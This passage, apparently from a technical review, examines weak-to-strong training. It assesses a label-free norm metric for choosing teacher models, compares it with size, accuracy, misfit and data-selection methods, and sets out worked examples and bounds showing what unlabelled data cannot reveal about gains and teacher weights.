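In each experiment, Xue and colleagues kept one strong model as the student and varied the teacher. For every teacher, they calculated the norm, ran weak-to-strong training and measured the student's test error.

| Student | Teachers | Tasks | Part trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | linear layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Justice, Commonsense | linear layer |
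| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA | whole model |

The first experiment uses a set-up from Charikar and colleagues, in which models predict physical properties of molecules. MolBERT was pretrained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on GuacaMol, a dataset of molecules. The teachers were pretrained on the same dataset for 1 to 50 epochs. They had only two layers, with widths of 64, 128 or 256.

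The second experiment uses embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. One of them, NV-Embed-v2, ranked first on a standard leaderboard for such models at the time. The tasks come from ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios that a model judges by basic moral concepts. The teachers vary widely in quality. One averages fixed vectors for the words in a text, so it ignores word order.

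The third experiment is furthest from the theory. Fine-tuning changes every weight, so the representations do not stay fixed. The experiment also uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, whereas the theorem assumes squared error. It follows the procedure of Burns and colleagues on science exam questions (SciQ), product reviews (Amazon Polarity) and commonsense reading comprehension (Cosmos QA). The teachers have between about 60 million and 770 million parameters.

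Xue and colleagues compared the norm with the student's error using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. They report strong correlations in all three experiments, on all eight datasets. Teachers with a lower norm tended to produce students with a lower error, even when fine-tuning changed the whole model.

### How they chose the settings

The metric has four adjustable numbers, an α and a β for the student and another pair that all the teachers share. In the molecular experiment, Xue and colleagues set all four to 0.1. In the ethics experiment, they used α = 0.001 and β = 0.0001 for the teachers and α = 0.05 and β = 0.01 for the student on both datasets. They later varied these settings over a grid and found a clear positive correlation in most cases, though some combinations gave a lower one. All four of their original values lie at one end or the other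 of that grid.

For the fully fine-tuned models, they tuned the settings separately on each dataset and reported the best result. They tried two values of α, the same for teacher and student, and seven values of β for each model, which makes 98 combinations. To choose the best combination, they needed the true error of the student trained by each of the 28 teachers. A developer without correct labels could calculate the norm, but could not repeat the choice of settings behind the reported correlations.

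The tuning doesn't explain the whole result, because even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets. If the norm and the student's error are roughly jointly normal, a correlation of 0.6 means the metric orders about 71% of teacher pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 28 teachers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. That range is probably too narrow, because the teachers are not independent. Seven belong to the LaMini family, and several others are closely related versions of T5.

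That floor of 0.6 applies to the activation vectors. Xue and colleagues mention in a footnote that last-layer embeddings gave worse results in this experiment, so labelled results also informed the choice of representation. They call the activation vectors a simple heuristic and suggest gradient features as a more principled alternative, which would also be closer to the theory of fine-tuning.

For a new task without labels, a developer would have to reuse settings from a different task. One set of values was used for all three molecular datasets and another for both ethics datasets, which suggests that settings can transfer between similar tasks. In the third experiment, the settings were tuned separately for each dataset, which suggests that reusing them could reduce accuracy somewhat.

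### Size and dimension as rival predictors

A bigger teacher is usually a better one, so the norm is only worth calculating if it predicts the student's error better than size does. It did in the molecular experiment, where some teachers of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128, and the norm reflected this. Xue and colleagues think the smaller models did better because they had trained for more epochs. If so, width and number of epochs together might have predicted the student's error nearly as well, and both are known in advance. Xue and colleagues report comparing the norm only with size.

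For the language models, size means the length of the activation vector instead of the number of parameters. Among the smaller models on Cosmos QA, those with vectors no longer than 8,000, vector length correlated poorly with the student's error, as did the number of dimensions left after the α threshold. The norm still correlated with the error. The pattern was similar for the smaller models on Amazon Polarity, with the same cutoff, and on SciQ, with a cutoff of 10,000.

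The failure of the second predictor matters for theories based on dimension because a count of the teacher's high-variance directions doesn't show whether the student has those directions or the task needs them. The norm at least reflects whether the student has them.

All three predictors were tested on the same teachers, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But excluding the larger models narrows the range of sizes, which weakens any correlation with size. The result shows that the norm can distinguish between teachers of broadly similar size. Across all 28 teachers, size may predict the student's error considerably better.

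### Whether the metric adds to the teacher's accuracy

In the lay summary of their paper, Xue and colleagues write that their quantity determines how much performance gain is possible, but their experiments measure the student's final error. The gain and the error can move in different directions, as the example with one feature per model shows. In that example, the student's feature is again the target, h is its squared correlation with the teacher's feature, and there is no label noise.

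| h | Norm | Teacher error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The norm ranks the students perfectly by error but does not reliably predict the gain, which is 0.16 for both the highest and the lowest norm. The teacher's error also ranks the students perfectly, because in this example it equals the square of the norm. The metric is therefore in effect an estimate of the teacher's error made without labels.

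Real teachers are more complicated, but the same explanation could account for much of the published correlation. Models with richer representations tend to make more accurate teachers and to cover more of the student's directions. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the link between similarity and improvement weakened greatly. Xue and colleagues report no such control. Accuracy alone might produce a high correlation across a set of teachers that ranges from averaged word vectors to modern embedding models.

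A useful test would compare teachers with the same accuracy. Suppose a film's rating is again the sum of independent plot, acting and soundtrack scores, and the student's features capture plot and acting. One teacher captures plot and acting, and another captures plot and soundtrack. Each misses one score, so both have an error of 1. The first teacher's student learns everything it can express and has an error of 1. The second teacher's student learns only the plot and has an error of 2. With exact projections, the norm is 0 for the first teacher and 1 for the second, so it identifies the better teacher even though both are equally accurate. If the norm also predicted the student's error among equally accurate real teachers, that would be strong evidence for the theory.

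The teacher's accuracy is also fairly easy to estimate in the standard set-up, since the developer has n correct labels to train the teacher. By holding back 200 of them for testing, the developer could measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about three percentage points. The metric is most attractive when labels are too scarce to spare 200, or when there are too many candidate teachers to fine-tune.

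The norm depends on the pretrained representations, so unless the developer adjusts β, a teacher trained on 100 careless labels gets the same score as one with the same features trained on 10,000 careful ones. The AlexNet teachers in Liu and Alahi's experiment shared all their features, so with one shared β the metric could not have distinguished them, although their PGR varied widely. The metric ignores differences in label quality and quantity because the theorem assumes that label noise is negligible. When noise is the teacher's main source of error, the metric therefore doesn't account for most of that error.

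The metric also can't be used to choose between students. If a strong model had no features relevant to any input, $P_s$ and the norm would both be zero. The prediction gap would be zero too, but only because the strong ceiling would be as useless as the student. This problem doesn't arise when the student is fixed, as it is in all three experiments.

In November 2026, Li and Cai described the metric as predicting trends "under particular representation models", which seems a fair summary. The models in the original tests are also old now. Qwen-7B, the only student whose weights were all trained, dates from 2023.

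### Choosing teachers by misfit

Another option is to train a student for each teacher and choose the teacher by the misfit between its predictions and its student's. Charikar and colleagues found that this misfit roughly equals the gain. Like the norm, the misfit requires no correct labels, but the two estimate different quantities.

| Choose the teacher with | Correct labels needed | Students to train | Quantity estimated |
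|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest norm | none, once α and β are set | none | worst-case prediction gap |
| Lowest error | a test set | none | teacher's error |
| Largest misfit | none | one per teacher | gain |
| Lowest error minus misfit | a test set | one per teacher | student's error |

Subtracting the misfit from the teacher's error avoids the problem of choosing by gain. But a developer who has a test set and has trained all the students could usually measure their errors directly. The combined rule is therefore more useful for understanding where the student's error comes from than for saving labels.

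The misfit does have one advantage over the norm because it comes from the trained models. It reflects the teacher that training produced, including its noise, and how fine-tuning changed the student's features. The norm only describes the two models' starting points.

### Choosing data instead of teachers

Other researchers keep the two models fixed and select the data. *Trust Functions* filters weak labels with a network that has to be trained on labelled examples. The network does not use the student's representation, so it estimates where the teacher is right rather than which of the teacher's mistakes the student would copy.

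*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* proposes a measure called overlap density, which is the share of inputs that contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can learn and a hard pattern that only the student can learn. The measure concerns data points, not feature subspaces. On these inputs, the teacher can use the easy pattern to give a correct label, and the student can learn from it which label the hard pattern indicates.

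Suppose that 1,000 film reviews include 500 that show their verdict only through word choice, 200 only through irony, and 300 through both. The overlap density is then 30%. Each cue equals the correct verdict (+1 or −1) when present and 0 when absent. The teacher responds only to word choice, so it has to guess on the 200 reviews that have only irony.

Plain least squares would lead a student with both features to copy the teacher exactly by using only the wording. With a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, the student instead learns weights of about 0.87 for wording and 0.07 for irony. The irony weight is small but has the right sign, so the student classifies all 200 irony-only reviews correctly. If no review contained both cues, the irony weight would be zero and the student would have to guess on the irony-only reviews too.

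The paper's procedure for finding such points needs no correct labels. It first selects inputs on which the teacher is confident, since these probably contain an easy pattern. It then looks among them for inputs that resemble the hard ones. Using this procedure to choose data sources improved results on a weak-to-strong training benchmark by 2.4 points over random sampling.

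## What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a student and its teacher each classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and disagree on 10% of them. Exactly one of the two is right about each of those reviews, so the student could be anywhere from 10 percentage points more accurate than its teacher to 10 points less accurate, depending on how often it is right about them. Unlabelled reviews show where the models disagree but not which one is right, so any prediction of the gain requires an assumption about the correct labels.

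Li and Cai work out exactly which facts about the correct labels are missing, and how many labels it takes to supply them.

### Several teachers and one student

In their setting, a developer has several teachers and trains one student on a weighted average of their labels, with weights that add up to 1. The developer has unlimited unlabelled inputs and can see every teacher's prediction on each one. The developer can also train any number of students and see their predictions.

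As in the earlier theories, the student depends linearly on its training labels, so training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. This holds for least squares on frozen features, with or without a fixed penalty, and for gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after a fixed number of steps.

Write f for the target, g for a teacher's predictions and s for those of its student. Expanding the two squared errors and subtracting gives

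$$\text{gain}=\|g\|^2-\|s\|^2-2\langle f,\,g-s\rangle.$$

The developer can measure the first two terms, but the third depends on the target. The difference in error between two students has the same form:

$$\text{error of }s_1-\text{error of }s_2=\|s_1\|^2-\|s_2\|^2-2\langle f,\,s_1-s_2\rangle.$$

### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Cai's main example has three independent quantities, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Teacher 1 predicts 2u + z + v and teacher 2 predicts −2u + z − v. The student's features are only u and z, so it drops the v term and predicts 2u + z when trained on teacher 1 and −2u + z when trained on teacher 2.

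In world A the correct value is u/2 + v, and in world B it is −u/2 − v. Everything the developer can observe is the same in both worlds.

Because u, z and v are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, a model's mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in its error. In world A, teacher 1's error is 1.5u + z, which gives a mean squared error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student's error is 1.5u + z − v, which gives 4.25, so the gain is −1. In world B, teacher 1's error is 2.5u + z + 2v, which gives 11.25, and its student's is 2.5u + z + v, which gives 8.25, so the gain is 3. For teacher 2 the results are swapped, with a gain of 3 in world A and −1 in world B.

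| | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, teacher 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| World A, teacher 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| World B, teacher 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| World B, teacher 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

The best teacher weights also swap between the two worlds. If teacher 1 has weight w and teacher 2 has weight 1 − w, the student predicts (4w − 2)u + z. Its error is (4w − 2.5)² + 2 in world A and (4w − 1.5)² + 2 in world B. The best w is therefore 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B, and each gives an error of 2. A developer who uses world A's weights in world B gets an error of 3.

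Equal weights give an expected error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without labels can guarantee a lower one. A method without labels behaves identically in the two worlds. If it produces a student whose coefficient on u is k, the excess errors are (k − ½)² and (k + ½)², whose average is k² + ¼. Nor can any such method guarantee better accuracy than random guessing when predicting the sign of the gain, because every method is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

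### Whether to train and which teacher to use

The two decisions depend on different parts of the target. Teacher 1's labels differ from its student's predictions only by v, so the misfit is 1 and the gain is 1 minus twice the target's coefficient on v. That coefficient is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gains are −1 and 3. The two students differ by 4u, so the choice of weights depends only on the target's coefficient on u. The coefficient on z affects neither decision.

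In general, whether training on weak labels helps depends on the target's projection onto the space spanned by the parts of each teacher's labels that the student drops. Which teacher is best depends on the target's projection onto the space spanned by the differences between the students trained on each teacher's labels. With m teachers, at most m numbers specify the first projection and at most m − 1 specify the second, however many features the student has.

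The part of the target that a plain least-squares student drops lies outside its feature subspace, while the differences between students lie inside it. The two projections therefore concern perpendicular parts of the target, and knowing either one does not help to find the other.

Knowing that the student can represent the target therefore lets us determine the gain from unlabelled data, but not which teacher produces the better student. The target then has no component along what the student drops, so the gain equals the misfit, as Charikar and colleagues found. Suppose the target is u/2 in one world and −u/2 in the other. Both teachers have a gain of exactly 1 in both worlds, so training on weak labels helps. But the student of teacher 1 has an error of 3.25 in the first world and 7.25 in the second, while the student of teacher 2 has the reverse. The best weights are still 5/8 in one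 world and 3/8 in the other.

If training penalizes large weights, even the gain is uncertain, because the student then shrinks the part of the labels it can express. Some of what it drops therefore lies inside its own subspace.

### What the teachers' training reveals

One could object that the teachers in this example are terrible. The target's variance is only 1.25, so a model that always predicted zero would beat both teachers and every student trained on them. Real teachers have learned the task from correct labels, which should rule out teachers this bad.

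Unlabelled data reveal more about the target if we know how the teachers were trained. If each teacher is a least-squares fit to unlimited clean data, its predictions are the projection of the target onto its feature subspace, so they give that part of the target exactly. Only the part perpendicular to every teacher's subspace remains unknown.

Li and Cai give a second example in which this still leaves both decisions open. The target is u + v + cz, where c is unknown. Teacher 1 has only the feature u and teacher 2 only the feature v, so their best-fit predictions are u and v. The student's single feature is u − v + 2z. It predicts (u − v + 2z)/6 when trained on teacher 1 and −(u − v + 2z)/6 when trained on teacher 2.

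Neither teacher's labels contain z, but the first student's predictions contain z/3 and the second's contain −z/3. Li and Cai call this z component the student's leakage. Whether the leakage helps depends on the sign of c.

| | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, teacher 1 | 5 | 4.83 | 0.17 |
| c = 2, teacher 2 | 5 | 7.50 | −2.50 |
| c = −2, teacher 1 | 5 | 7.50 | −2.50 |
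| c = −2, teacher 2 | 5 | 4.83 | 0.17 |

Both teachers have an error of 5 in both worlds, which is better than the error of 6 from always predicting zero. Even a developer who knew the teachers' exact accuracy therefore could not tell which world they were in. The strong ceiling's error is also the same in both worlds, at 3.33.

In general, the hidden part of the target affects these decisions only through leakage. If no student leaks, the developer can work out every gain. If all the students leak equally, the hidden part shifts all their errors by the same amount, and the developer can work out the best weights but not the gains.

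In an example of equal leakage, the target is the same, but teacher 1 has the features u and v, teacher 2 has only u, and the student has the features u + z and v. The student predicts (u + z)/2 + v when trained on teacher 1 and (u + z)/2 when trained on teacher 2. Both predictions contain z/2, but the second lacks v, so its error is higher by exactly 1 whatever c is. The developer therefore knows that teacher 1 is the right choice, but not whether to train a student on it, because the gain from doing so is c − ½.

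When the training rules are known, a developer who knows the gains also knows the best weights. However, a developer who knows only that the student can represent the target knows the gains but not the best weights. The two results do not conflict, because they assume knowledge of different parts of the target.

Real teachers follow such rules only approximately, because their labels are noisy and finite in number. If the teachers' predictions depend only weakly on some part of the target, a small departure from the rule can cause a large error in the inferred target.

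### How many correct labels close the gap

In the first example, one noise-free label would distinguish world A from world B, because each target is the negative of the other. A developer who doesn't know there are only two candidates has to estimate the target's coefficient on u. Multiplying each correct value by u and averaging over n inputs gives an estimate with variance 1/n, and weights based on it have an expected excess error of 1/n. With 100 labels, this error is 0.01, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

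Li and Cai's general bound for choosing weights is

$$\text{expected excess error}\le\frac{v_0^2\,d}{n}.$$

Here v₀² is an upper limit, at any input, on the mean square of the part of the label that the developer cannot already predict, including noise. The number of labels is determined by d, which they call the unresolved trace. It has the same formula as the overlap dimension but uses different subspaces, one containing the differences between students and the other containing everything that the teachers' training rules leave hidden. If the developer knows none of these rules, everything is hidden and d is the number of independent differences between students, at most m − 1.

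With nine teachers and v₀² = 1, d is at most 8, so 800 labels guarantee an expected excess error of at most 0.01. If known training rules reduce d to 2, 200 labels are enough. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the student's representation. Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Finding the sign of a gain takes a different number of labels, which depends on the gain's size. A gain half as large takes four times as many labels. Checking many teachers at once can take more, depending on what the student drops from each. In a simulation where the developer had to get every sign right 90% of the time, about 100 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 teachers if the student dropped the same component from all of them. If it dropped unrelated components, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for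 256.

Labelling a random sample of inputs can also miss the ones on which two students differ. If they differ on only one input in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will include none of those inputs about 90% of the time.

The developer could instead train the strong model directly on the correct labels. Li and Cai find that weak supervision is worth using if these labels are few compared with the number of directions the target effectively occupies in the strong model's features, and if some mixture of the teachers is already good. In a simulation where the target lay mostly in a few of the strong model's 50 directions, a well-tuned strong model trained only on correct labels began to outperform weak supervision at a few hundred labels. It did so with fewer labels if the developer did not know the teachers' training rules.

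### What this means for label-free metrics

In the second example, the operator-norm metric of Xue and colleagues has the same value for both teachers, although one student's error is about 50% higher than the other's. The student's feature makes the same angle with u as with v, so with exact projections the norm is 0.91 for both teachers. Since the target's mean square is 6, the resulting upper bound on the prediction gap is 5. The true gaps are 1.5 for the better teacher and 4.17 for the worse one, so the bound holds in both worlds.

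A metric computed without labels takes the same value for any two targets that are consistent with the same observations. If the student's predictions differ from its teacher's at all, and nothing restricts the target, some targets make the gain positive and others make it negative. No such metric can therefore guarantee the sign of the gain for every target.

A ranking of teachers can still be right on most tasks if real targets seldom resemble these examples. The correlations that Xue and colleagues found on eight datasets are evidence for this. Li and Cai's simulations suggest that the reliability of a ranking depends heavily on the direction of the teachers' errors. When the errors of ten teachers pointed in random directions, the teachers' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of their students. When each teacher's error tended to lie mostly inside or mostly outside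 the student's subspace, the correlation fell to 0.34. The simulations do not establish which case is closer to real models.

A guarantee requires an assumption about the target or the teachers. Several would be enough, including a limit on the size of the hidden part. In the second example, the gain from teacher 1 is 2c/3 − 7/6, which is positive only if c is above 1.75, and the gain from teacher 2 is positive only if c is below −1.75. A developer with good reason to think c lies between those values could conclude without labels that both students are worse than their teachers, but which student is better would still depend on the sign of c.

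Under two assumptions, a developer can recover the target itself from unlabelled data. In the earlier example with one feature per model, the teacher's feature had a squared correlation of 0.6 with the target y, and the student predicted 0.6y. Suppose the developer knows that the target is some multiple of the student's feature and that the teacher is a noise-free least-squares fit. The developer can then measure the 0.6 by comparing the two models' features on unlabelled inputs. Dividing the student's predictions by 0.6 reduces the error from 0.16 to zero.

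Li and Cai show that choosing teachers requires each teacher's error to be uncorrelated with the predictions of the students trained on the *other* teachers. This differs slightly from a common assumption in methods that combine imperfect labellers, which is that each labeller reports the target, perhaps rescaled, plus an error unrelated to the others' errors. If Li and Cai's condition holds and there are at least three teachers, unlabelled data provide everything needed to choose the weights except one overall scale, barring some degenerate cases. Estimating that scale adds an expected excess error of at most v₀²/n for any number of teachers, but the gains remain unknown. The condition may often fail in practice, since Goel and colleagues found that capable language models tend to make similar mistakes.

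Unlabelled data from the new task cannot confirm the assumption about errors or the teachers' training rules. If all the teachers share an additional mistake, for instance, their disagreements stay the same. Evidence for these has to come from elsewhere, such as labelled tasks that resemble the new one or records of how the teachers were trained.

### Students that do not learn linearly

The formula for the gain holds for any student, linear or not, because it only compares two sets of predictions with the target. So without labels, the sign of the gain is just as uncertain under full fine-tuning.

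When the student learns linearly, every mixture of labels produces a mixture of the same m students, so only m − 1 missing numbers are needed to compare them all. If fine-tuning changes the features, or if the developer retunes the penalty for each mixture, each mixture can produce a student that is not a combination of the others, and comparing it with them takes another number. The theorems also assume squared error, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, so their label counts may not apply to fine-tuned language models.
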